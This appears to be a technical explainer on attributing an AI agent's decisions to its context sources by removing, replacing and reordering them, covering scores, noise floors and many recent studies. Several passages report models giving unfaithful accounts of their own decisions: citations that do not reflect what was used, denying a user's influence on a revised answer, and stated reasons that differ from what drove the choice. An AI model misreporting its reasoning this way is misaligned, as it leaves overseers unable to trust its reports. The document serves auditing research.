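# Measuring how much an AI agent's decision depends on each of its information sources, by removing and reordering the sources

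## What it means for a decision to depend on a source

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or issuing a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. Before each choice, the software assembles a context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Besides the user's messages, the context can hold the kinds of material listed in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026): retrieved content, tool observations, program outputs and memory. People who build or audit agents often want to know which of these mattered for a particular action. One way to find out is to remove or move a piece of the context and let the model decide again.

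A *source* is any unit of information in the context that an experimenter can remove, replace or move as a whole. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the word almost the same way. Its sources are subsets of the context's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and a source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, depending on the application. A *decision* is the action or answer under study, or one part of it, such as the choice of tool. *Ablation* means removing a source, or replacing it with something uninformative, and observing the decision again.

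A language model reads all its sources as one sequence of tokens, so people decide where one source ends and the next begins. The software often samples each output token at random from probabilities that the model computes, so identical input can lead to different decisions.

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that her parcel never came and asks for a refund. The shop's customer-service agent looks up the order, and its context then holds a courier record with the status "lost in transit" (source A), a warehouse message that repeats this (source B) and the shop's refund policy, which allows refunds for lost parcels (source C). The agent approves the refund. Only A, B and C can be removed from the context, so the customer's request always stays.

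### Four questions about one source

Did the refund depend on the courier record? That sounds like one question, but it could mean any of these:

- Necessity: would the agent have decided otherwise without the record?
- Sufficiency: would the record alone have produced the approval?
- Share: how much of the total effect belongs to the record?
- Justification: does the record make the approval correct, or permitted?

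To keep things simple, suppose that the agent approves whenever its context holds the policy and at least one report of the loss. Delete A, and the refund still goes through because of B. Delete B instead, and it goes through because of A. So neither report is necessary, although deleting both stops the refund. The policy is necessary. None of the three is sufficient, since A without C is a lost parcel with no permission to pay for it, but A and C together are enough, and so are B and C. (Three sources make eight combinations, and a table of scores for all eight would hold every one of these answers.)

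Most ablation experiments test necessity. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence by sampling the model's answer with all the external information present, then sampling several answers with one piece missing and everything else fixed, and checking whether the answer changed. On this definition, a piece of information that reinforces an answer the model would give anyway is non-influential. The model may well have processed the information, but its answer did not depend on it in this sense. A model's training can therefore have the same effect as source B. If the model would approve most refund requests with no paperwork, the courier record is unnecessary even when it is the only report of the loss, and the experimenter cannot remove the training from the context. Tests of sufficiency have the same limitation, because "alone" can only mean alone among the sources that the experimenter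 is able to remove.

Share is harder, because it needs a rule for dividing things up. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models weigh sources of differing quality, varies the sentiment of four sources independently, estimates the effect $\Delta_s$ of each source on the output, and divides:

$$\text{share}_s = \frac{\Delta_s}{\sum_{t} \Delta_t}$$

With four sources, a 25% share means equal weight. In the refund case, applying the same division to single removals gives the policy 100% of the credit and the two reports none, because removing only A or only B doesn't change the decision. Yet the agent would not have paid without at least one of them. Each report makes a difference only when the other is missing, which never happens with single removals, so a better rule has to look at combinations.

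Removing inputs and dividing credit among them are both older than today's agents. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, explained the decisions of neural text models by erasing parts of them, from single dimensions of word vectors to whole input words, and measuring how much the log-likelihood of the correct label fell. They also trained a search procedure to find the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision. Their models were recurrent networks for tasks such as sentiment classification, far smaller than current language models, but the operation is the same. The rule for dividing credit comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) as a way to value each player's part in a cooperative game. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*,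 later described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players are sources and the payoff is support for the decision, a source's value is the average support it adds over all the orders in which the sources could join the context.

Ablation does not measure whether a source justifies a decision. Suppose the courier record belongs to another customer's parcel and the agent has no other report. Removing the record stops the refund, so the decision depends entirely on the record, but the refund is still a mistake. A valid policy can also justify a refund that the agent would have approved without the policy.

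Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a fact in its context and generates something false, a search for support may find nothing, while a search for causes should find the misread fact. *Trust, but Don't Verify* shows that a source can influence a model even when its statistics are impossible. In marketing and public health, such a source had a share of influence close or equal to that of a source with valid statistics. The gap was larger only in the venture-capital domain, which suggests that the models partly discounted the bad figures there. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), tool-using agents acted less often after losing access to a decisive record, but the paper warns that this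 drop does not necessarily indicate correct refusals.

### Why a citation is not a measurement

Many systems print citations beside their answers, but these citations are part of the output, not a record of what the answer depended on. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the source to construct the claim. A model can recall an answer from its training data and then attach a document that happens to confirm it. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader can't discover this by checking whether the document supports the claim.

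Adding a few words to a passage can change which source a model cites without changing its answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, a question and five retrieved passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from an answer sentence, added them to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

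Across four question-answering datasets the citation followed the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% of cases. Taking the words out again restores the original context exactly, and the model ran without random sampling, so the planting accounts for the whole of each rate. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did about as badly. (The experiment had enough data to catch a difference of roughly seven percentage points, so smaller changes could have slipped through.)

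Khan and Bhuyan treat these rates as the frequency of unfaithful citations, which is slightly more than the test shows. If a citation moves after the planting, the test shows only that the marker follows surface wording. The passage it originally pointed to may still have shaped the answer. A citation may also stay put even though the answer never depended on the passage it points to. Testing whether the answer depended on a passage requires removing that passage.

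Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this in *ProvenAI* for the question whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. They removed the retrieved passages one at a time and compared each new answer and its citations with the originals. One of the cited passages had only a weak effect, and seven uncited passages changed the output. The count of seven is somewhat doubtful because the cut-off for "influential" is the median effect within the example (or a fixed floor, if that is higher), so about half of the passages pass it by design. The example shows that a passage's citation and its effect on the output can disagree, but a single example with a 3-billion-parameter model can't show how often they do.

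### Why the agent's own account is not one either

Asking the agent what influenced its decision produces new text, generated from a context that now includes the question. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses a setting where the experimenter knows the true answer to that question. An agent gives an answer, a user pushes back, and the agent finally has to state whether the user's message changed its answer, and why. The agent revises its answer only in response to such a message, so the message must have caused any revision. The study calls a reply that gives the message no role "denial of influence".

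The reasoning a model writes before it decides can fail to show that the decision depends on a source. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events from news articles. They removed one article at a time, for 1,303 removals over 354 questions, and measured how much the stated probability and the text of the reasoning changed. They also compared repeated runs on the unchanged prompt, to account for ordinary variation in wording. The two changes were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.215, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order). In 460 removals the probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs.

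Some of the 107 may be false alarms. Each probability is an average over only three runs, so part of the movement could be sampling noise, in which case there was no real effect for the model to mention. In a companion test, the experimenters inserted a fabricated article, and the same model adopted its evidence and openly cited it in 81.2% of 489 questions. Written reasoning clearly carries information about what moved a decision, but it is incomplete, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone what is missing.

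### Stated reasons against fitted choices

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) directly compares models' stated reasons with their choices. Each problem offers two options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In the medical version, the options are drugs, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal is the best patient outcome over five years. Each option beats the other on at least one attribute, so there is always a trade-off. The model must reply with the letter of its chosen option and the single most important attribute, for instance "A. Safety."

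Freedman and Toni generated 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing, and dressed each of them in a medical, a policy and a software version. They varied the order of the attributes, swapped which option came first, and sampled every prompt three times. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with more reasoning and one with less. For every combination of model, setting and theme they then fitted a logistic regression to the choices:

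$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute $f$ (from −2 to 2), and $\beta_f$ is the fitted weight of that attribute. The attribute's contribution is $\beta_f d_f$, and the driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice.

As an example with invented weights, suppose efficacy has weight 1.2, safety 0.8 and durability 0.5, with $\beta_0 = 0$. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety, one level worse on durability and equal on adherence. The contributions are 1.2, 1.6, −0.5 and 0, which sum to 2.3 and give a predicted probability of choosing A of about 0.91. Efficacy has a larger weight than safety, but safety is the driver because the two drugs differ more on it. If the model replies "A. Efficacy.", the regression has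 predicted the choice correctly, but the stated reason does not match the driver.

The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all four attributes equally, so the fitted weights captured something about each model's priorities. The attribute that the model named matched the driver in 61.0% of cases. Random guessing would match half of the choices but only a quarter of the drivers, so the gap between 80.4% and 61.0% is not itself a measure of poor self-knowledge. The named attribute and the driver disagreed in 42.0% of cases where the two largest contributions were nearly equal, but in only 11.0% where one contribution was clearly larger than the rest. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute (packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border), the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases,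 which shows that they were not naming attributes at random.

However, the driver is inferred from a regression, which could be wrong when it disagrees with the model's stated reason. Freedman and Toni tested this by ablation. From three combinations of model and theme, they collected 314 cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed. For this test, they defined the driver relative to the choice the model had actually made. Removing the driver changed the choice in 186 cases (59.2%), while removing the named attribute changed it in 113 (36.0%). When they set the attribute to medium for both options instead of removing it, the rates were 59.6% and 30.6%, respectively.

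Chance probably accounts for part of each rate, because in the main experiment two answers to the same problem, across orderings and repeats, agreed on the choice only 73.3% of the time even when nothing was removed. But chance should raise both rates, and it does not explain why one is so much higher. The stated reason often did influence the choice, but in these disagreements it was usually the weaker influence. The tasks were short, synthetic comparisons between two options, and Freedman and Toni leave open how far the result applies to more complex decisions, such as one based on a courier record, a warehouse message and a page of policy.

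## Choosing the decision, the sources and the score

Before removing any sources, an experimenter must define the decision, decide where one source ends and the next begins, and choose a number to measure support. These choices can change the result even when the agent and context stay the same.

### The decision

One action usually contains several choices. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that cancels a reservation. The choice of the cancellation tool depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. Asking which source mattered for "the cancellation" mixes these two choices, so the paper's method takes an auditor's question as part of its input.

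In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the parts of a tool call in their ablations. Each of their 450 tasks has one tool choice and two argument values, and they label the sources and compute scores separately for all three. In their running example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice, and the agent's memory holds an out-of-date address. That address has no bearing on whether the agent should call the email tool, but the agent could wrongly use it as the recipient. If the experimenter treated the whole call as one decision, a wrong recipient and a failure to send anything would both count as "changed".

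A decision can also be an event that several different outputs would satisfy, such as "flagged". In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, a language model acts as judge, and a second check compares the judge's verdict with the regulations it cites. A fixed rule can also flag a case because of a linked wallet, whatever the judge decided. To be escalated to a suspicious activity report, a case must also have a risk score of at least 0.70.

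Chaughule and colleagues varied the risk score on 120 cases while keeping the other evidence fixed. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, this moved the probability of a flag by only 0.037. Changing only the score given to the fixed rules moved the probability of escalation by 0.32. The risk score therefore matters much more when the decision being measured is escalation than when it is flagging.

### The sources

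A unit can be as small as a sentence or as large as a channel, such as everything that comes from the agent's memory. The channel is the natural unit for deciding whether to disconnect the memory, but finding a single bad record requires smaller units.

When a unit is split, the effects of its parts don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the refund policy has two sentences, one allowing refunds for lost parcels and one defining "lost", and removing either lowers the probability of a refund from 0.9 to 0.1. Each sentence then has an effect of 0.8, for a sum of 1.6, but removing the whole policy also lowers the probability by only 0.8. Merging units can create an effect that the separate units lacked. The two reports of the lost parcel have no effect when removed one at a time, but become necessary when merged into a single unit.

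The effect of removing several sources together is often close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) compared the effect of removing a paragraph with the summed effects of removing its sentences one by one. On examples from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, the two correlated at 0.97. But only a few passages influence the answer in tasks like this, so most paragraphs score near zero by both measures, and the correlation can be high even if the sum is far off for one paragraph.

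Liao and colleagues also tried merging sources. They measured the share of the influence on each decision that involved unauthorised sources, meaning material that the application's rules do not allow to settle that decision. Merging the eight sources per task into an average of 7.0 or 6.7 groups raised this share from 34.5% to about 36%. The small change is reassuring, but the merging was mild, and they do not claim that the result would hold if the sources were divided entirely differently.

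A unit of any size has to be removable without breaking the prompt. Liao and colleagues always keep the system instructions, tool descriptions, output format and question, so a low score reflects missing evidence rather than missing information about the tools or the answer format. When Chaughule and colleagues capped the context at 2,048 tokens, the cap cut off part of the judge's standing instructions, and two different models each returned no valid verdict in any of 720 calls. Treated as an ablation, this result would make the lost text seem decisive for every transaction, but it shows only that the judge needs its instructions.

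When one component of a system is switched off, the rest of the software still has to run. Chaughule and colleagues therefore give each component they switch off a fixed, valid output: the judge abstains, the check on its citations lets everything through, and the wallet rule never triggers.

Removing a source from a conversation history also requires care. If an experimenter deletes a tool's result but leaves the call, the input may be invalid, and the model's earlier reasoning may still contain the deleted information. According to OpenAI's developer changelog, GPT-6.2 changes how one interface preserves reasoning when someone edits the beginning of a conversation. An experimenter who removes an early source through such an interface should check what remains of the reasoning that followed it.

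### The score

The score $v(S)$ is the number that records support for the decision when only the sources in the set $S$ are present. If the decision is a recorded string of $m$ tokens, and $q_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the context and the earlier tokens of the string, then the probability of the whole string and its logarithm are

$$p(S) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} q_t(S), \qquad \log p(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log q_t(S)$$

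Liu, Kandpal and Raffel use the log-probability, so the effect of a source is the log-probability of the original response with all the sources minus its log-probability without that source. The log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, compare the probability of the decision with the probability of any other outcome.

A change that is large on one score can be small on another. In the table below, removing a source lowers the probability of the recorded action from 0.9 to 0.7 in one case and from 0.009 to 0.007 in the other. Logarithms are natural. The last row assumes that the agent has only two possible actions, at a distance of 1 from each other.

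| Score | Change from 0.9 to 0.7 | Change from 0.009 to 0.007 | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.002 | Token probabilities |
| Log-probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | Token probabilities |
| Log-odds | 1.35 | 0.25 | Token probabilities |
| Share of runs that repeat the recorded action | 0.20 on average | 0.002 on average | Text |
| Energy distance between the sets of actions | 0.08 | 0.000008 | Text |

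Log-probability depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it scores a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 the same as a fall from 0.009 to 0.007, even though the first would alter one run in five and the second one in five hundred. Log-odds separate these two cases but magnify changes near certainty. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is 2.31 in log-odds, more than the fall from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the agent would act differently in less than one run per hundred. Probability is the easiest of the three scores to interpret if the question is how often the agent would have acted differently. The logarithmic scores are useful for finding influence that has not yet changed the action.

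For a string of several tokens, Liao and colleagues add up the log-odds of each token, which is not the same as the log-odds of the whole string. If two tokens each have probability 0.9, the sum is 4.39, while the string has probability 0.81 and log-odds of 1.45. The sum also grows with the length of the string, so they compare scores only for the same string.

The choice of score affects how cases rank. Liao and colleagues ranked 5,400 combinations of model and decision by the share of influence that involved unauthorised sources, once with summed log-odds and once with summed log-probability. The rank correlation was 0.633, and the top fifths of the two rankings overlapped by only 36.5%. An auditor with time to inspect only the top fifth would therefore see mostly different cases depending on the score.

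### Working without token probabilities

To score a recorded action exactly, the experimenter must supply its tokens and read the probability the model gives each one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but it is harder through commercial APIs. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models of the o3 generation lists token log-probabilities as unsupported, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the same restriction for the GPT-5 series. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format. These reports cover particular versions, and support can change with the next one. Even an API that returns probabilities may do so only for the tokens the model has just generated, which may not match the recorded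 action.

One workaround is to ask the model whether the context supports the recorded action and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token. Liao and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, removing the unauthorised competing sources and measuring how far the answer shifted. They used decisions that their audit of open-weight models had ranked high or low for unauthorised influence. For GPT-4o-mini, the average shift was 3.69 in the high group and 2.98 in the low group. For GPT-4o, the averages were nearly the same, at 1.41 and 1.45. The workaround also measures the model's judgement of a proposed action, which can respond to a source differently from the action itself.

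With text alone, the straightforward method is to run the agent repeatedly and count how often it takes the recorded action. Counting ignores what the agent does instead. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, compare the full sets of actions. They had a language model mark apparently useless passages in an agent's earlier reasoning, deleted them, and sampled 16 next actions with the passages and 16 without. An action is a tool call with its arguments, or the visible reply if there is no call. The distance between actions $a$ and $b$ depends on the sets of tokens $T(a)$ and $T(b)$ that they contain:

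$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|T(a) \cap T(b)|}{|T(a) \cup T(b)|}$$

If two refund calls each contain ten distinct tokens and differ only in the amount, they share nine of the eleven tokens that appear across both calls, so their distance is 0.18. This distance measures wording, so refunding the wrong amount can produce a smaller distance than rephrasing a harmless reply.

Zeng and colleagues combine the distances into an energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the two sets minus the average distance within each set:

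$$\mathcal{E}(A,B) = 2\,\overline{d}(A,B) - \overline{d}(A,A) - \overline{d}(B,B)$$

Subtracting the distances within each set accounts for how much the agent's actions vary anyway. The significance test shuffles the 32 actions into two random groups of 16, repeats this 2,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled groups are as far apart as the real ones.

On software-engineering tasks, deleting the marked passages produced a significant shift in 3.0% of turns, compared with 25.0% for deleting all the earlier reasoning. About 5% of turns would pass the significance cut-off by chance, so the 3.0% gives no reason to think that any particular turn changed. Across all turns together, the shift was detectable (p = 0.007), but it was only 1.8% of the natural spread between unchanged runs. On a second set of tasks, involving general tool use, the figures were 10.5% and 37.9%, so the marked passages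 did sometimes matter there.

### Scoring the recorded action or letting the agent act again

Fixed-action scoring measures how strongly the model still supports the action it took, while generating a new action shows what it would do now. In one experiment, Liao and colleagues added a statement that competed with the correct tool or argument and changed only the label of its source. The statement lowered the summed log-odds of the correct answer by 2.08 on average when labeled "trusted" and by 1.10 when labeled "untrusted". But when models generated complete actions under both labels, the tool or argument in question differed in only 5.4% of cases. (The scores come from four models, and the actions from the same four plus one more.) The actions were generated without random sampling, so support for an action could fall a long way before the model chose a different one.

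Fixed-action scoring avoids sampling noise, but it can make a change in wording look like a change in decision. If removing a source makes the agent write "40.00" instead of "40", the recorded string loses probability even though the refund is the same. Researchers can instead generate actions and convert them to a common form before comparing them, as Liao and colleagues do. But Liao and colleagues also count unreadable output as incorrect, so a removal that only garbles the output looks as if it changed the decision.

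Scoring a fixed action also differs from running the agent again when the model reasons before acting. A new run produces new reasoning, but a fixed-action score needs some reasoning text placed before the action. If that text is the original reasoning, it may repeat information from the removed source.

### The noise floor and the number of runs

The noise floor is how much the decision or score varies between repeated runs on identical input. Chaughule and colleagues found a high noise floor when they tested RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious an Ethereum address looks. Rerunning the identical input changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses, the same number as inserting high-risk tags, so that number is not evidence that the tags affected the grade. The final label changed for at most one address in each group of 20, because a fixed rule turns every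 grade into the same label. They replaced the original model with a small local one, so these figures are weak evidence of how RiskTagger normally performs.

To measure the noise floor, the experimenter runs the unchanged context twice as many times as one condition requires, divides the runs at random into two groups, and calculates the "effect" between them as for a real removal. Repeating the division shows how large an effect can arise when nothing has changed. These runs are best interleaved with the ablation runs, because a provider may update its model or software in between. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how agents divide a measurement budget between new candidates and repeat tests, reran its original prompts on the same day as a reworded version. In the reruns, the share of repeat tests differed from the earlier runs by at most 1.1 percentage points.

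When the score is the share of runs that take the recorded action, the standard error of a difference between two conditions with $n$ independent runs each is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 with 20 runs per condition, the standard error is about 0.122. The difference of 0.2 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error is 0.055 and the same difference is about 3.7 standard errors. The fall from 0.009 to 0.007 would need nearly 16,000 runs per condition to reach 2 standard errors, so counting is impractical for actions this rare and token probabilities are nearly essential.

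Estimating an average over many cases takes fewer runs per case. In the main evaluation of *From Evidence to Action*, each agent attempted each of 656 cases three times. That can give a fairly precise overall rate, but three runs reveal very little about why an agent acted as it did in any one case.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An experimenter who tries three definitions of the decision, three ways of dividing the context into units and five scores has 45 analyses to choose from. If no source had any effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test would be $1 - 0.95^{45}$, or about 90%. The chance is lower in practice because analyses of the same runs overlap, but reporting only the most striking result would still be misleading. Writing down the decision, units, score, number of runs and significance threshold beforehand prevents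 the experimenter from choosing an analysis by its result, although the chosen score may still be a poor one.

Chaughule and colleagues also wrote down what would prove their claims wrong. In one control, they hid the risk score from both the judge and the rules, and stated that their method would be in doubt if changing the score still had an effect larger than the noise floor. All 600 of the judge's replies were identical, character for character, at the two score levels.

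They did change one setting, the threshold for a rule that clears a flag when every linked wallet scores low. They first set it at 0.10, then saw from the wallet scores that the rule could not affect any case the judge had flagged. Before calculating how much any component contributed, they raised the threshold to 0.50, the wallet model's own decision threshold. They also report results for lower thresholds. Making the change before that calculation is much safer than making it after seeing which components come out as important, and disclosing it lets readers judge it.

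The four follow-up experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had a looser safeguard. The researchers designed them after the original analyses, then froze the protocol, code, model configuration and list of comparisons before each stage. They did this internally, so readers cannot verify it.

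## Removing one source at a time

The simplest ablation removes one source and leaves everything else in the context. If $N$ is the set of all the sources, the leave-one-out effect of source $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

where $N \setminus \{i\}$ means all the sources except $i$. A positive effect means that the source supported the decision, and a negative one means that it counted against it. Suppose the shop's agent approves the refund with probability 0.90 when all three sources are present, 0.88 without the courier record, 0.89 without the warehouse message and 0.10 without the policy. The effects are then 0.02, 0.01 and 0.80.

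To measure them:

1. Recover the exact context from which the agent made the decision, and check that the source is in it.
2. Score the decision on the unchanged context, with enough runs to measure the noise floor.
3. Remove or replace the source, change nothing else, and score the decision again with the same number of runs.
4. Subtract the second score from the first and compare the difference with the noise floor.
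5. Put the source back before removing the next one.

The first step is easy to skip. The software that runs an agent, often called its harness, may drop older material from the context without notice. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a harness that lost a third of all tool results while 93% of the model's context window (the most text it can take in) was empty. A log may still list a lost result, but removing that result again can't affect the decision.

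With log-probability as the score, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel need one pass of the model over the full context and one more for each source, so 50 sources take 51 passes. Counting actions over 20 runs per condition would take 1,020 runs for the same 50 sources. (Faster approximations exist for long contexts.)

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing an agent's behaviour to earlier parts of its record, divides an action's log-probability by the number of tokens in the action. This makes long and short actions easier to compare, but it shrinks an effect that is confined to one argument. If removing a source lowers the log-probability of one token by 2 in a 40-token tool call and leaves the other tokens unchanged, the total effect is 2 but the average per token is 0.05.

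### What to put in the source's place

Removing a source always changes something besides its content, and what else changes depends on the replacement.

| Replacement | Question it answers | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What would the agent do without this source? | The context is shorter, later sources move forward, and numbering may reveal a gap |
| Blank of equal length | The same, with the other sources in their places | The context contains a stretch of unusual filler |
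| Neutral text | Does the decision need this content, or just some text of this kind? | The neutral text may carry information of its own |
| Contradicting version | Does the decision follow the source's content? | The context gains evidence for a different decision |
| Same text, different source label | Does the decision depend on where the text appears to come from? | The new label may not suit the text |

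Deleting a source comes closest to what would happen if someone disconnected it. Deletion works well for whole documents but badly for parts of sentences. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) points out that deleting part of a sentence often breaks the grammar and makes the output erratic. One of the paper's methods instead uses a second model to write a bland substitute that fits the sentence.

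Blanking out a source keeps the other sources in place, but the filler itself can make the model's response less likely. *OmniTrace* (2026) hides a random text passage with two kinds of filler, blank tokens and a single average embedding that replaces every token (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). The average embedding lowered the log-probability of the response by 1.70 nats (natural-log units) per token, whichever passage was hidden, so each token became about 5.5 times less likely on average. Blank tokens lowered it by only 0.03 nats, or about 3%. An experimenter who used the average embedding would conclude that every passage mattered a great deal. For video and audio inputs, the two fillers gave nearly the same results, so a filler that is safe for one kind of input may not be safe for another.

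*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) puts a special placeholder token where each hidden word was, and argues that this avoids unnatural input. I'm less sure

 that this holds for agents, because an obvious gap may prompt an agent to go looking for what is missing. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the hidden tokens where they are and alters the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, so that no position can draw on them. This preserves length and position without any visible filler, but it requires access to the model's internals.

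It is hard to write neutral text to replace a real record. If the courier record now reads "no status available", the agent may take this to mean that the parcel is still on its way. Comparing the neutral version with plain deletion shows whether the wording itself affects the decision.

A contradicting version combines two effects, the loss of the original evidence and the arrival of opposing evidence:

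$$v(\text{original}) - v(\text{altered}) = [v(\text{original}) - v(\text{removed})] + [v(\text{removed}) - v(\text{altered})]$$

Suppose the courier record is the only report of the loss. The agent approves the refund with probability 0.90 with the record, 0.30 without it, and 0.05 when its status is changed to "delivered". Changing the status lowers the probability by 0.85, of which 0.60 comes from removing the report of the loss and 0.25 from adding a false report of delivery. Reporting 0.85 as the effect of the original record would overstate how much the approval depended on it.

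Changing only a text's source label separates the effect of its content from the effect of its apparent origin. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models as agents that choose items for a user, such as products or hotels. Hiding which site an item came from weakened the agents' preference for certain sites, and relabelling an item with a preferred site made them choose it more often. When an item met one requirement fewer than its rival, agents still chose it about two-thirds of the time if it came from a preferred site and the rival came from a disfavoured one. They almost never chose it if it came from a disfavoured site and the rival came from a preferred one.

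Judgements of text show a similar pattern. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models evaluate 4,800 statements and varied only the stated author. The models agreed closely when no author was named, but much less when one was. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives models conflicting facts that are equally plausible, to separate the effect of a source's credibility from differences in the facts themselves.

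Deleting a document together with its label removes the influence of both. The deletion can also change how much other labels matter. *Source Preference in the Wild* found that missing information can trigger a model's preconceptions about a site, and that supplying the information reduces the preference.

### Withholding a decisive record

*From Evidence to Action* applies single-source removal to agents that investigate before they act. The experiment uses 43 cases in which the agent should look up several records and then take exactly one action. Each case has a withheld version, in which one decisive record is unavailable, and 22 also have a contradicted version, in which an altered field violates a condition for the action. The task and tools stay the same. The three agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in the harness associated with its model family. They started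 every case from scratch, so an agent could search differently when the record was missing.

Withholding the record lowered the probability of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, depending on the agent. The agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the completed runs without the record.

Contradicting the record lowered the probability of acting by 54.5 to 70.0 points, but this range comes from only 20 to 22 cases per agent and isn't directly comparable with the effect of withholding the record. When DeepSeek and GLM ran in a different, shared harness, the two changes had almost the same effect on identical cases. DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 cases whether the record was withheld or contradicted, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 when it was withheld and 6 of 22 when it was contradicted.

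The experiment doesn't establish that the agents ignored the missing record in half of the cases, because they may have been looking for it. In 65 of the 66 withheld runs that included an action, the agent called the tool that normally returns the record. DeepSeek's average number of calls to this tool rose from 1.12 to 2.57, and the other two agents' averages also rose. However, the counts include all calls to the tool, so they don't show whether an agent asked for the exact record or noticed its absence before acting.

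Some of the fall in actions may reflect invalid outputs rather than refusals. For GLM, four of the 43 comparisons involved an invalid output, which counts as no action. Each agent attempted each withheld case only once, so the confidence intervals describe variation between cases, not between repeated runs of the same case.

Follow-up tests on the same cases changed how the agents learned about the missing record. In one test, the agents received the relevant tool responses directly, still without the record. Out of 43 cases, DeepSeek acted in 18, down from 23, GLM in 14, down from 20, and Qwen in 13, down from 23, although only Qwen's drop was clearly different from zero. In another test, the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of cases in which the agents acted fell to 6 for DeepSeek, 10 for GLM and 6 for Qwen.

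This result is strange because the claim seems to encourage the action. Perhaps it drew attention to the gap, or perhaps the agents distrusted a claim they couldn't confirm. A general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Silently omitting a record is evidently a different replacement from omitting it and having its absence come up in conversation, so experimenters should say which one the agent faced.

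When an agent can keep working after a source is removed, its decision alone may understate the effect. *TraceBench* (2026), which has agents look for root causes in time-series data, removed the background information about the domain. Accuracy fell by 20 to 32 percentage points, and total token use rose in three of four conditions even though the prompt was shorter. This suggests that the agents tried to make up for the loss with more analysis. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, agents that could get a lost tool result another way did extra work but did not lose accuracy. Recording tool calls and tokens alongside the decision can reveal this extra work.

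### Comparing with random removals

Removing any material from the context can change a decision, regardless of what the material says, and the noise floor doesn't measure this effect. To measure it, the experimenter also removes randomly chosen material of the same size and compares the effect with that of removing the source.

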